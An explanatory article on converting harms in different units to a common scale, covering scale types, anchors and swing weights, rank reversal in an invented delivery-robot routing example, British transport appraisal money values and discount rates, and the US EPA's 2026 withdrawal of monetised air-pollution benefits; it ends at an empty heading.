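# Putting harms measured in different units on a common scale

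## What a common scale for harms requires

A common scale for harms is a rule that converts measurements in different units into scores that a decision maker can add and compare. A transport ministry needs one when a road scheme saves travel time but causes deaths. An engineer choosing a route for a delivery robot needs one to weigh delay, battery charge, the risk of hitting somebody and the number of passers-by recorded on camera, since no physical law converts any of these into another.

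Two fields have worked out most of the theory. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing among options that do well on some objectives and badly on others. The study of composite indicators applies the same arithmetic to indices that rank countries on, say, innovation or environmental performance. Both fields usually count a high score as good, but a higher *harm score*, the number a harm receives on the common scale, means a worse harm. Subtracting a score between 0 and 1 from 1 converts between the two conventions. The *native unit* of a harm is the unit it is measured in before any conversion, such as minutes or injuries per million trips.

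Combining harms measured in different units into a single total requires converting each one to a common scale and then weighting the results. Both steps depend on what kind of numbers the original measurements are.

### Scale types and their arithmetic

The usual classification of measurement scales comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens was answering a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether anyone can measure a sensation. He proposed classifying scales by which changes to the numbers leave their information intact. Lengths in inches and centimetres record the same facts, so a statement about lengths should hold in both. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates this principle as a rule that analysts should use only statistics that stay the same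 when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another.

An ordinal scale records only order. Suppose residents rate a robot's noise as low, medium or high. A planner can code the answers equally well as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 10, since both codings preserve the order. The resident at the median or any other percentile is the same in both codings, but the relative distances between answers change. Medium is halfway from low to high in the first coding and a ninth of the way in the second.

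On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example, and clock time is another. Any change of the form x′ = ax + b (with a positive) preserves the information in the scale. Means and differences are therefore meaningful, but ratios of values are not, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

A ratio scale has a real zero, meaning none of the thing, and allows only a change of unit, x′ = ax. Minutes of delay, kilowatt-hours, injuries per million trips and counts of people recorded all belong here, and for them "twice as much" is a factual claim. (Stevens also has a nominal scale, in which numbers serve purely as labels, like those on football shirts. It is no use for scoring harm.)

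The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example of a calculation that the scale doesn't support. Two imaginary countries have temperature and humidity readings for two successive years. The index divides each reading by that of the leading country and averages the two results. Country A's index rises from 0.94872 to 0.94875 when temperature is in Celsius, but falls from 0.96477 to 0.96452 when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. The changes are tiny, but their direction depends on the unit because dividing one temperature by another requires a scale with a true zero, which neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit has.

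Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply all this. Stevens himself did not want to ban averaging ordinal ratings, which psychologists did constantly and often fruitfully, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complaining that people who use the scheme to design statistical software ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection may well be right for exploring a data set, but a common scale for harms trades a step on one harm against a step on another, so it requires knowing the size of each step. Domínguez-Torreiro's *Step 4 Normalisation* (2023), training material from the Joint Research Centre, similarly cautions index builders that equal gaps in rank,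 or between points on a rating scale, may not represent equal differences in what is being measured.

### The linear value function

A *value function* is the line or curve that turns a reading into a score. The simplest is a straight line through two *anchors*, reference values in the native unit that fix points of the common scale. If L is the reading that scores 0 and U the reading that scores 1, a reading x scores

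s = (x − L) / (U − L).

On a scale from 0 to 1 anchored at delays of 0 and 30 minutes, a 15-minute delay scores 0.5. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual, uses the same method on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are better. If 200 new jobs score 0 and 1,000 score 100, a project that creates 600 jobs scores 50.

The formula works for any interval scale. If we replace every x, including the anchors, with ax + b, the b cancels within both the numerator and the denominator, and then the a divides out. Celsius and Fahrenheit therefore give the same score. The formula fails for ordinal readings, as the two codings of "medium" showed.

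Whether ratios of scores are meaningful depends on the lower anchor. If the anchor is a true zero, a score of 0.8 means twice the harm of 0.4. If it is something else, such as the quickest route available, a score of 0 means only "as low as the anchor", and ratios of scores are not meaningful. *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that, on such a scale, a score of 80 does not represent five times the performance of a score of 16.

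Using a straight line also means treating every native unit as equally important, so that going from 25 minutes to 30 is as bad as going from 0 to 5. The British manual accepts this for most practical purposes, with exceptions. People's reactions to noise do not rise linearly with decibels, and in the manual's example of office space, extra floor area adds less and less value beyond about 250 square metres. A value function that flattens in this way, called a *bounded curve*, limits how much any single harm or benefit can add to the total.

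Analysts have a handful of standard conversions. The OECD illustrates them with average years of schooling in 23 countries, where the figures run from 7.1 to 12 and Finland has 10 (higher is better in this case):

- **Min-max:** (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which gives Finland 0.59.
- **Z-score:** (x − mean) / standard deviation, which gives 0.26.
- **Distance to a reference:** x divided by a target or benchmark, which gives 0.83 against the best country, the United States.
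- **Rank or percentile:** the position of x in the order, which puts Finland 15th from the bottom, or at a percentile of 65.2.

Ranks and percentiles discard the distances between readings, including how far an extreme value lies from the rest. The other conversions are all linear and differ only in their anchors, the readings they set to 0 and 1. Min-max sets the lowest reading in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. A z-score puts 0 at the mean and 1 at one standard deviation above it. Dividing by a benchmark keeps 0 at zero and puts 1 at the benchmark. Domínguez-Torreiro makes this link explicit for min-max and distance to a reference by writing both with a lower and an upper "goalpost". An analyst who picks one of these conversions therefore also picks a pair of anchors for every harm, perhaps without checking what they are.

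### The weighted sum

Once every harm has a score, the usual next step is to multiply each score by a weight and add:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights are positive and sum to 1. The option with the lowest S does the least harm, by this reckoning.

The sum assumes, among other things, what decision theorists call preference independence, meaning that the rate at which someone would trade delay for energy does not depend on how many injuries or recordings there are. The OECD considers this a very strong condition and quotes a counterexample from plant science, in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together stunt growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. An additive score would understate that damage.

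The sum also allows full *compensation*, meaning that a good result on one harm can make up for a bad result on another, however bad. In another of the OECD's examples, where higher scores are better, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and a second scores 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, the two tie. Multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root instead gives 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. Whether the countries should tie is a judgement about the harms, and anyone who chooses a sum has already made that judgement. Some methods avoid full compensation by comparing options in pairs and counting how many criteria favour each.

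A common scale also requires weights. In a weighted sum, each weight multiplies a score that runs from one anchor to the other, so the weight is the value of moving that harm from its lower anchor to its upper one, compared with the same move on the other harms. A weight chosen on this basis is called a *swing weight*. Most people read a weight as a statement of importance, such as safety 40 per cent and cost 20 per cent, but the 40 per cent is meaningful only with a stated range, such as 0 to 10 injuries per million trips. Equal weights also depend on the anchors, because using them means judging all the swings to be equally bad, and the anchors determine the size of each swing.

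### Three routes for a delivery robot

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A delivery robot can take route A, B or C, and its operator has measurements of four harms for each route.

| Route | Minutes | kWh | Injuries per million trips | People recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 0.5 | 2 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 100 |
| D | 15 | 1.0 | 22 | 100 |

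The operator gives every harm a weight of 0.25 and begins with *local scaling*, which takes the anchors from the options under comparison. For routes A, B and C, the anchors are 5 and 15 minutes, 0.5 and 1.0 kWh, 2 and 6 injuries, and 20 and 100 people. Route A is best on time and privacy and worst on injuries, so its scores are 0, 0.6, 1 and 0, and its total is 0.40. Route B scores 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, for a total of 0.375. Route C's total is 0.75, so the robot should take B, which has the lowest total.

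Now suppose someone adds route D, which is worst or equal worst on all four harms. No sensible operator would send a robot that way. But D has 22 injuries per million trips, so the upper anchor for injuries rises from 6 to 22, while the other anchors stay the same. Route A's injury score drops from 1 to (6 − 2)/(22 − 2) = 0.2, and its total drops to 0.20. Route B has the fewest injuries, so its injury score stays at 0 and its total stays at 0.375. The robot should now take A, although no reading for A or B has changed.

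This is a *rank reversal*, a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third. The fourth route need not be extreme to cause one. A would have come out ahead, at 0.372, even if D had caused only 6.5 injuries per million trips. Adding D also changes the order under methods other than min-max. With z-scores from the same readings, B does better than A before D is added (−0.32 against −0.27) and worse afterwards (−0.45 against −0.86). When ranks are added up, A and B tie at 7 points each with three routes, and A wins by 7 to 7.5 with four.

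*Fixed scaling* sets the anchors independently of the options; the decision literature often says "global" for this. Let the operator choose 0 to 30 minutes, 0 to 2 kWh, 0 to 10 injuries and 0 to 200 people. Route A then scores 0.167, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which averages to 0.3167, and B scores 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.3, which averages to 0.3125. B wins narrowly. Route D can do nothing about it, because A's total now depends only on A's readings and the anchors. (D's own injury score is 2.2, above the top of the scale. The operator can let it stand or cap it at 1, and a cap would make 22 injuries look no worse than 10.)

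The narrow win depends on the anchors. Raising the upper anchor for injuries from 10 to 20 puts A ahead, at 0.242 against 0.288. The lead changes at about 10.4 injuries per million trips, so an operator who had rounded the anchor slightly differently would have sent the robot another way.

| Anchors | A | B | C | D | Minutes that offset one injury per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, without D | 0.400 | **0.375** | 0.750 | – | 2.5 |
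| Local, with D | **0.200** | 0.375 | 0.650 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| Fixed, injuries 0 to 10 | 0.3167 | **0.3125** | 0.433 | 0.925 | 3.0 |
| Fixed, injuries 0 to 20 | **0.242** | 0.288 | 0.383 | 0.650 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the exchange rate between injuries and delay that each set of anchors implies. In the first row, one more injury per million trips adds as much to the total as 2.5 more minutes on every trip. Over a million trips, one injury therefore counts as much as 2.5 million minutes of delay, or nearly five years. Adding D cuts that figure to less than a year, even though nobody decided that injuries had become less serious.

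### An anchor is part of the weight

The algebra behind that column is short. One harm contributes w(x − L)/(U − L) to the total, so each extra native unit adds

w / (U − L).

This is the price of a native unit: what one more minute, or one more injury per million trips, costs on the common scale. Double the anchor range and keep the weight, and the price becomes

w / 2(U − L) = (w/2) / (U − L),

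which is half what it was, and exactly what it would have been had the range stayed put and the weight been halved. Moving L also shifts the total by a constant, but the shift is the same for every option and cannot alter their order. Revising an anchor therefore revises the weights, whether or not anyone meant it to. To keep the old prices, the operator must multiply the weight by the new range over the old. With injuries on 0 to 20, that means doubling their weight relative to the rest, to 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the other harms, and B returns to first place.

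Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, tested how much this matters in indices that governments use. They changed only the anchors, keeping the data and the official weights the same. Their first case was the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. Its biodiversity habitat indicator has theoretical anchors of 0 and 1, but the countries' readings range only from 0.252 to 0.786. They replaced the theoretical anchors with the lowest and highest readings, which by the formula above nearly doubles the indicator's effective weight. Countries kept the same order on that indicator, apart from ties due to rounding. In the broader category of ecosystem vitality, some countries rose by as many as nine places, and in the overall index countries moved up or down by as many as four.

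Kelemen and colleagues' second case was the Digital Economy and Society Index, which the European Commission uses to track member states' digital progress. Its indicator for artificial intelligence is the share of enterprises using the technology, with an upper anchor of 75 per cent. The highest value in the 2022 data was Denmark's 24 per cent. Lowering the anchor to 39 per cent, still well above every country's value, moved Denmark ahead of Finland to the top of the whole index and swapped two other pairs of neighbours further down. Kelemen and colleagues list 17 indices, including these two, whose scoring uses anchors of this kind. A shift of a few places is modest, and they chose the habitat indicator partly because it would respond strongly. But governments watch their rank, and the usual checks on the official weights would not have revealed the effect.

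In principle, an analyst can keep the choice of scoring scale from changing the ranking of options by working out the weights again whenever the scale's endpoints change. *Multi-criteria analysis* assumes this is done when it states that the choice between local and global scaling should make no difference to the ranking. That is consistent with the warning in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* that the ranking depends on the scoring scales when the weights stay constant. British appraisal guidance in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* accordingly treats swing weighting, which takes into account the gap between the best and worst option on each criterion, as the critical element of the method.

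People are bad at adjusting their weights when a range changes. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected experiments that compared how far people changed their weights with how far they should have. On an index where 1 is a full correction and 0 is none, two of the studies averaged 0.34. Results varied with the method of asking. In one study, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and explicit trade-offs up to 0.78.

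Monat illustrates the problem with a choice between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and divides the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. Local scaling stretches the $200 gap across the whole price scale, so the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points out of 10, against 3.0 for the most expensive, which is the best on everything else. (The article prints the 3.0 as 0.3, apparently by mistake.) A full correction for the range lowers the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car then wins easily. A partial correction that matches an index of 0.62, as with better questioning, gets most of the way to the right weights, but it leaves the weight on price at about 0.51, and the cheapest car still wrongly wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

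Monat proposes taking the anchors from the decision maker's wider experience. For three televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200, anchors of $4,000 and $6,000 shrink the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive from 10 points to 0.75. Monat then recommends ordinary importance weights, and doubts that swing weights are wise on such scales because they would seem to count the range twice. The algebra does not support this recommendation, because a weight has to suit the range it multiplies, whether wide or narrow. The robot's two fixed anchors for injuries, for example, gave opposite answers under the same weights. Importance weights work only if the person giving them has the range between the anchors in mind, which makes them swing weights. The advantages of fixed anchors are that irrelevant options cannot move them and that whoever sets the weights can do so once, against ranges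 that stay the same.

However, someone must be responsible for setting fixed anchors. The British manual lists the extra judgements needed to decide where the extremes lie as a disadvantage of global scaling. Kelemen and colleagues found that the builders of the Environmental Performance Index use the best or worst country's reading for some anchors, percentiles of the data for others, and theoretical limits or global policy goals for the rest. An *authorised anchor* is one set and published by a body with the standing to decide it. An *anchor version* is a dated edition of a whole set of anchors, and without it nobody can tell whether a score moved because the harm changed or because the scale did. The OECD points out that when new data stretch the range of a min-max index, its makers must recalculate the old scores to keep the years comparable. The Digital Economy and Society Index avoids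 this by holding its thresholds fixed from one edition to the next, with room for growth. As a result, one indicator had an anchor of 75 per cent when the leading country stood at 24 per cent.

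## Money values in British transport appraisal

The British government puts the effects of a transport scheme on a common scale by converting them into pounds. The Department for Transport publishes the conversion rates in its *TAG data book* (2018), a workbook it revises about twice a year. (TAG is short for transport analysis guidance.) An analyst making the case for a bypass looks up the price of an hour of lorry time, a serious injury and a tonne of soot, multiplies each price by the change the bypass would cause, and adds the results. Savings count as positive and harms as negative, so a higher total is better in this section.

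In the delivery robot example, the price of a native unit was a by-product of dividing a weight by an anchor range. On a money scale the price comes first. The department publishes a price p for each native unit, and a scheme that changes the quantities by x₁, x₂ and so on has the total

S = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

Each value function is a straight line through zero, and its scale does not depend on which options are being compared, so adding a very poor design to the list cannot reverse the order of two others. Compensation is still complete, because enough saved hours will outweigh a death. The number of hours needed depends on the prices, which the department obtains in different ways for different harms.

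### Hours of travel

Until recently, British transport appraisal valued an hour of a lorry's time at the cost of employing the driver. This ignores the value of that time to the lorry's owner. In its own guidance, the department told modellers to use about twice the official value when predicting which roads lorries would take, though the official value still applied when they valued the results.

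The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025) on road freight, a notice of revisions for the May 2026 edition, bases the value of time on a stated preference survey instead of the driver's cost. In such a survey, researchers offer people hypothetical journeys that differ in time and cost, and infer the value of an hour from their choices. The new value for a lorry is £87.00 an hour in 2023 prices, equivalent to paying up to £43.50 to arrive half an hour sooner. The department takes this to cover both hauliers and the firms whose goods they carry. It also recommends repeating the calculation with values 15 per cent higher and lower, a range based on the survey's 95 per cent confidence interval. The survey found some evidence that trips to ports are worth more, but the department didn't trust this enough to act on it.

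The value of time for a van carrying freight is £22.83 an hour, based on industry costs and wage statistics. For a van on other work, such as a repair call, it is £20.92, which also reflects the cost of the driver. The values for passengers' time come from a national study of 2014 to 2015, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025) on appraisal data, and vary with the mode, purpose and distance of the trip.

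The department also puts a money value on unreliability, which it measures by the standard deviation of travel time. It values each minute of standard deviation at 0.58 of a minute of travel time for lorries, 0.7 for freight vans and 0.4 for cars. Cutting the standard deviation of a lorry's travel time by 10 minutes is therefore worth as much as shortening the journey by 5.8 minutes.

These prices also rise over the life of a scheme. In appraisal, the value of a passenger's hour rises by 1.5 per cent a year in real terms, so an hour saved 60 years from now is worth 2.4 times as much as one saved today, before discounting. Freight values grow more slowly because only the wage part rises with earnings. Wages make up about 70 per cent of the value for a freight van and 25 per cent for a lorry. Between 2010 and 2075, the lorry's value grows about a fifth as much as the passenger's.

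### The value of preventing a death

The Department for Transport bases its value for a death on survey questions about small changes in risk. People do pay for slightly safer cars and put up with slightly riskier roads, but nobody can sensibly say how much money they would take in exchange for certain death. The department's method note, *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain*, explains that the valuation has been based on willingness to pay since 1993 and that the latest survey behind it dates from 1997.

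Suppose a safety scheme would cut the yearly risk of dying on the road by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. Nobody knows whose life it will save, but on average there will be one death fewer each year. If these people would pay £11.17 each for the reduction, on average, they would together pay £1,117,000 to prevent one death. In general,

value of preventing a death = average payment / reduction in risk.

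The £11.17 payment matches the department's 2012 figure for the "human costs" of a death, meaning grief, suffering and the lost enjoyment of life. The department then adds the victim's lost output and the cost of medical care.

| £ per casualty, 2012 prices | Lost output | Medical and ambulance | Human costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 585,716 | 1,006 | 1,117,101 | 1,703,823 |
| Serious | 22,566 | 13,671 | 155,226 | 191,463 |
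| Slight | 2,385 | 1,012 | 11,363 | 14,760 |

On this scale, one death counts as much as nine serious injuries or 115 slight ones. The values rise with GDP per head, so current appraisals use higher ones. Even at the 2012 value, preventing a death is worth as much as saving about 19,600 lorry hours at the new rate.

Dividing by such a small risk reduction makes the result sensitive to small errors. With a reduction of 1 in 100,000, each extra pound in the average answer adds £100,000 to the value of preventing a death, and people find it hard to say whether such a reduction is worth £11 or £15 to them. The formula also assumes that the payment shrinks in proportion to the risk. It gives a rate for small risks spread over many people and does not show what society should spend to rescue a miner from a collapsed tunnel.

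Another weakness is that the data are old. The 2012 figures use the 1997 survey, calculations of lost output from the same year, and data on the medical costs of fatal cases from 1984–85, all scaled up with GDP per head. New Zealand's experience suggests that an indexed value can end up far from a new estimate. Officials there had adjusted the value of preventing a fatality by a price index since 1991, and it stood at about NZ$4.9 million in 2022. The economic consultancy NZIER reports that the new value in 2023 was NZ$12.5 million, with a range of 8.1 to 16.9 million. It is not known whether a new British survey would cause a similar increase.

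British bodies also differ in the measures they use. The OECD points out that the Treasury's general appraisal guidance of 2022 gave a value for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health, but none for a prevented death. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, publishes its own costs per case of injury or illness in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. It recommends testing how far results depend on these values because the uncertainty is considerable. Within transport, road and rail share one value for a prevented death, which was £1.14 million in 2002, in 2000 prices, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 cc1242-3W*.

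### Carbon and air pollution

The government bases its carbon values on its emissions targets, not on what people say they would pay. A tonne of carbon dioxide is worth roughly what it costs to avoid the last tonne that the target rules out, so a stricter target raises the value even if scientists' estimates of the damage stay the same. All departments use the same series of values, which the data book reproduces. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2024) on the spring data book adds a correction for emissions that fall under the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, in which polluters buy allowances. Analysts subtract the part of the carbon value that the allowance price already covers, to avoid counting it twice.

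Air pollution is valued using damage costs, which are estimates of the harm that a tonne of emissions does to health, productivity, buildings and the environment. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs calculates them, and the transport department copies some into the data book. The May 2026 edition, version 2.03, adopted a new set. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) on appraisal updates reports that the central national cost rises by 9 per cent for nitrogen oxides (NOx) and by 34 per cent for PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. The notice attributes the increases to new measurements, better modelling of how pollution spreads, and trends in mortality, population and inflation.

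| £ per tonne, 2023 prices | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5, national | 36,663 | 104,799 | 340,431 |
| PM2.5, road traffic in central London | 207,281 | 593,662 | 1,876,312 |
| PM2.5, road traffic in rural areas | 15,721 | 45,059 | 140,982 |
| NOx, national | 1,531 | 9,337 | 31,644 |

The high national value for PM2.5 is more than nine times the low one, and for NOx the ratio is about 21. Quoting £104,799 to six digits therefore implies more precision than the estimate has. The 34 per cent revision is small by comparison, since the old and new central values are both well inside the new range. An analyst can be fairly confident in a scheme that comes out ahead at both the low and high PM2.5 values, £36,663 and £340,431. If the answer changes between them, it depends on the choice of the central value, and readers can't tell this unless the analyst also reports the low and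 high results. The uncertainty also varies between harms, since the value of lorry time has a range of only 15 per cent either way.

Location matters even more than the range. A tonne of PM2.5 from traffic in central London costs 13 times as much as a tonne in the countryside, because more people breathe it. Analysts who have modelled pollution concentrations can use a second set of values, priced by concentration instead of by tonne. One microgram of PM2.5 per cubic metre costs £65.95 per person per year, in 2025 prices, so lowering the average concentration by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre in a town of 100,000 people is worth about £660,000 a year.

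### Editions and notices

Each edition of the data book is numbered, so it serves as an anchor version in the sense of the first section, with prices in place of anchors. The department also announces changes in advance. According to the update log of the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2025), the five editions from November 2023 to December 2025 each came out between five and eight weeks after a notice. The department gives longer notice of larger revisions. For freight time, it published its research in October 2025, held an event, invited comments, and issued a trial version of the data book in December, five months before the values were due to take effect. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming changes and previous versions of TAG* keeps the old notices and editions, so anyone can look up the prices behind an old appraisal. In 2026 the department promised to add a spreadsheet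 linking to all previous versions.

In May 2025 the department moved its base year, the year whose prices it uses and to which it discounts, from 2010 to 2023. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2024) calculates that this raises all present values by 116.11 per cent. A reader who compared two reports without checking their editions might conclude that a scheme had more than doubled in value. But costs and benefits rise by the same factor, so the ratio between them and the ranking of schemes stay the same. The increase for PM2.5, by contrast, changes the trade-off because it gives soot more weight relative to time and injuries.

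Other revisions correct mistakes. In October 2025 the department announced that the values for business travellers on buses in one table came from the wrong group of trips. The correction, due in the December edition, lowered them by 40 to 70 per cent. An earlier entry in the log lists corrections to the value of preventing a casualty. Analysts can use edition numbers to tell which appraisals such an error could have affected. But two schemes competing for money in the same month may still have totals from different editions, because the department lets analysts judge whether an update is worth the effort for the decision at hand.

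### A road scheme under two editions

This example is invented, apart from the damage costs. A county wants to relieve a congested junction and has two designs that cost the same, prevent the same injuries and emit the same carbon. Design A saves car passengers time worth £300,000 a year but adds 0.4 tonnes of PM2.5 and 3 tonnes of NOx. Design B saves time worth £255,000 and adds 0.1 tonnes of PM2.5 and 1 tonne of NOx. Dividing the new national central values by 1.34 for PM2.5 and 1.09 for NOx gives approximate old values of £78,200 and £8,570.

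| £ per year | A, December 2025 | A, May 2026 | B, December 2025 | B, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 300,000 | 300,000 | 255,000 | 255,000 |
| PM2.5 | −31,300 | −41,900 | −7,800 | −10,500 |
| NOx | −25,700 | −28,000 | −8,600 | −9,300 |
| Total | **243,000** | 230,100 | 238,600 | **235,200** |

Design A leads by £4,400 under the old edition, and B leads by £5,100 under the new one, although neither design has changed.

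The figures in this example were chosen carefully so that the revised prices would change the result. Design A's extra pollution costs £40,600 a year at the old prices and £50,100 at the new ones, so the revision matters only if A's advantage in time is worth an amount between those two. At £45,000, A wins under the old edition and B under the new one; at £35,000 or £60,000, the same design would win under both. The range of damage costs within the new edition has a far larger effect, which a county would miss if it checked only whether its appraisal was up to date. With the low damage costs A wins by about £31,000, and with the high ones B wins by about £120,000.

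The illustration leaves out lorries, whose time also has a new price in the May edition. The department expects freight to make up a larger share of the benefits as a result. On a road with heavy lorry traffic, this would favour the faster design and could cancel the effect of the higher price put on soot.

### The discount rate changes in late 2026

The department counts a road's effects for 60 years after it opens. To add up effects from different years, analysts divide each by (1 + r)ᵗ, where t is the number of years ahead and r is the discount rate. The Treasury sets this rate in *The Green Book* (2013), the appraisal guidance that all departments must follow. As of May 2026, the rate was 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years and 3 per cent for the next 45. Health effects had a lower rate, which started at 1.5 per cent. A pound of ordinary benefit 30 years ahead was therefore worth 36 pence,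 and a pound of health benefit 64 pence, so the exchange rate between travel time and health depended on when each occurred.

The May edition also added a test for schemes that last more than 50 years, using a discount rate of 3 per cent for the first 30 years. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) on the Green Book gives an ethical reason for it: part of the standard rate reflects impatience, and applying one generation's impatience to people not yet alive is hard to defend.

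Within six months, 3 per cent had become the main rate. After complaints about discounting during a wider review of the Green Book in 2025, the Treasury commissioned an independent study and published it in *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). The reviewers' report, HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, adds a risk premium of 1 per cent for standard projects. Schemes that protect society against severe shocks, such as preparations for a pandemic, get a premium of −0.5 per cent and a rate of 1.5 per cent, because their benefits are greatest when times are bad. These figures imply a rate of 2 per cent before the premium, so the rate for an ordinary road is 3 per cent. The Chancellor confirmed the cut to 3 per cent in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University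 of York (2026), where one of the two lead reviewers works.

The Treasury revised the Green Book on 28 October 2026. On 5 November, the Department for Transport announced five changes to the data book for December. One covers discount rates, and another introduces a new method for raising freight values over time, months after the previous one. The others cover the price of charging an electric car, vehicle tax on electric cars, and the usual economic and population forecasts.

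Changing the discount rate by half a percentage point has a large effect over a long period. At 3.5 per cent, £1,000 in 30 years' time is worth £356 today, and at 3 per cent it is worth £412, or 16 per cent more. Suppose a sturdier bridge costs £1 million more now and saves £2.6 million in 30 years. The saving is worth £0.93 million today at 3.5 per cent, which is less than the extra cost, but £1.07 million at 3 per cent, which is more. The junction designs would rank the same at either rate if their effects were the same every year, since the discount rate would scale both totals equally.

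### Objections to pricing harms

One objection to prices based on willingness to pay is that they follow income, since richer people can pay more to save an hour or avoid a risk. The department calculates values of time by income band for modelling who will travel, but its appraisal values vary by mode, purpose and distance, and it puts the same price on every death. This answers most of the objection for safety. It works less well for time, because income can affect which mode people choose, so a separate value for train passengers may partly reflect what they earn. The value of a passenger's hour also grows faster than that of a lorry's as the country gets richer, so their relative values in future years depend on how much growth is assumed.

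Critics also complain that some effects have no price and so add nothing to the total, as if they did no harm. (An effect can also lose its price, as happened in American air-pollution rules.) The government has long replied that the total doesn't settle the matter. The minister who gave the value of a death in 2002 said in the same answer that decisions rested on a wide range of criteria besides cost-benefit ratios. But the Treasury's 2025 review still found too much emphasis on these ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026) maintains that the new guidance has ended decisions based on single metrics. This is the Treasury's account of its own reform, and it is too early to tell whether ministers now choose differently.

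The objection that totals hide who bears the harm is harder to answer, because adding up removes that information. Under the damage costs, moving a tonne of soot from central London to the countryside improves the total by more than half a million pounds, and the harm to the villagers who breathe it is counted only as a smaller negative number. The department responds by reporting the distribution alongside the total. Its standard tables record gains and losses by group, a separate unit of the guidance covers distributional effects, and since the freight revision a summary table has to show how much of the time saved belongs to freight.

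Much of the political argument has been about regions, with mayors in the north of England claiming that the method favours London. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that the method itself was biased towards certain regions. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (2026) interprets the outcome as a change in emphasis and application that keeps cost-benefit analysis in place. However, HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts* announced that departments should not use benefit-cost ratios to compare investments in different regions. This gives up part of the purpose of a common scale, since a single price list should in principle let departments compare a bypass in Kent with one in Cumbria.

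In October 2026 the government also announced that it would let places submit joint business cases, in which a housing scheme and a transport scheme for the same town are assessed together. The government's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* argues that officials miss or undervalue an area's wider potential when they assess projects one at a time. This is a criticism of adding up separately estimated values, which assumes that the value of a new road does not depend on whether anyone builds houses beside it.

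## A money value withdrawn from US air-pollution rules

In January 2026 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5. It announced the change in a rule on combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines that drive power-station generators and pipeline compressors. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants. In the rule, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA says it will keep counting tons of emissions but will not monetise the benefits until it is confident enough in the modelling. It still gives compliance costs in dollars.

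Analysts can still measure the harm from these pollutants, but without a money value they have no authorised way to place it on the common money scale.

### From tons to dollars

EPA used to estimate how a change in emissions would alter the concentration of pollutants in the air, how much people would breathe in, and how many would fall ill or die. It then put a money value on each case. When it had no time to model the air, it used "benefit per ton", an average from earlier modelling of a similar industry. Avoided deaths made up 98 per cent of the monetary benefits for particles and 95 per cent for ozone. EPA valued each death at $12.8 million in 2022 prices, based, as in Britain, on what people would pay for small reductions in risk.

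EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) applied this method to the proposed version of the turbine rule. It put the benefits of lower NOx emissions from 2025 to 2032 at $200 million to $670 million, before subtracting the harm from extra ammonia and carbon dioxide. Dividing those benefits by the tons of NOx avoided, both discounted at 2 per cent, gives roughly $26,000 to $87,000 a ton.

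E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* contrasted the $670 million forecast for the proposed rule with the lack of any such forecast for the final rule. But the proposal would have cut emissions by 2,659 tons in 2032, while the final rule cuts them by 15 to 296 tons, so most of the $670 million would have disappeared even if EPA had kept its old prices.

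The final rule tightens the limits for some turbines and relaxes them for large, efficient ones that run at no more than 45 per cent of capacity. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) estimates that the stricter limits cost $19.4 million and that the relaxed one saves between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, because efficient turbines burn less gas. The rule therefore saves between $33.8 million and $87.0 million in total, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The analysis reports NOx in tons in a separate table and describes the health effects in words in a chapter.

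### Was the old precision false?

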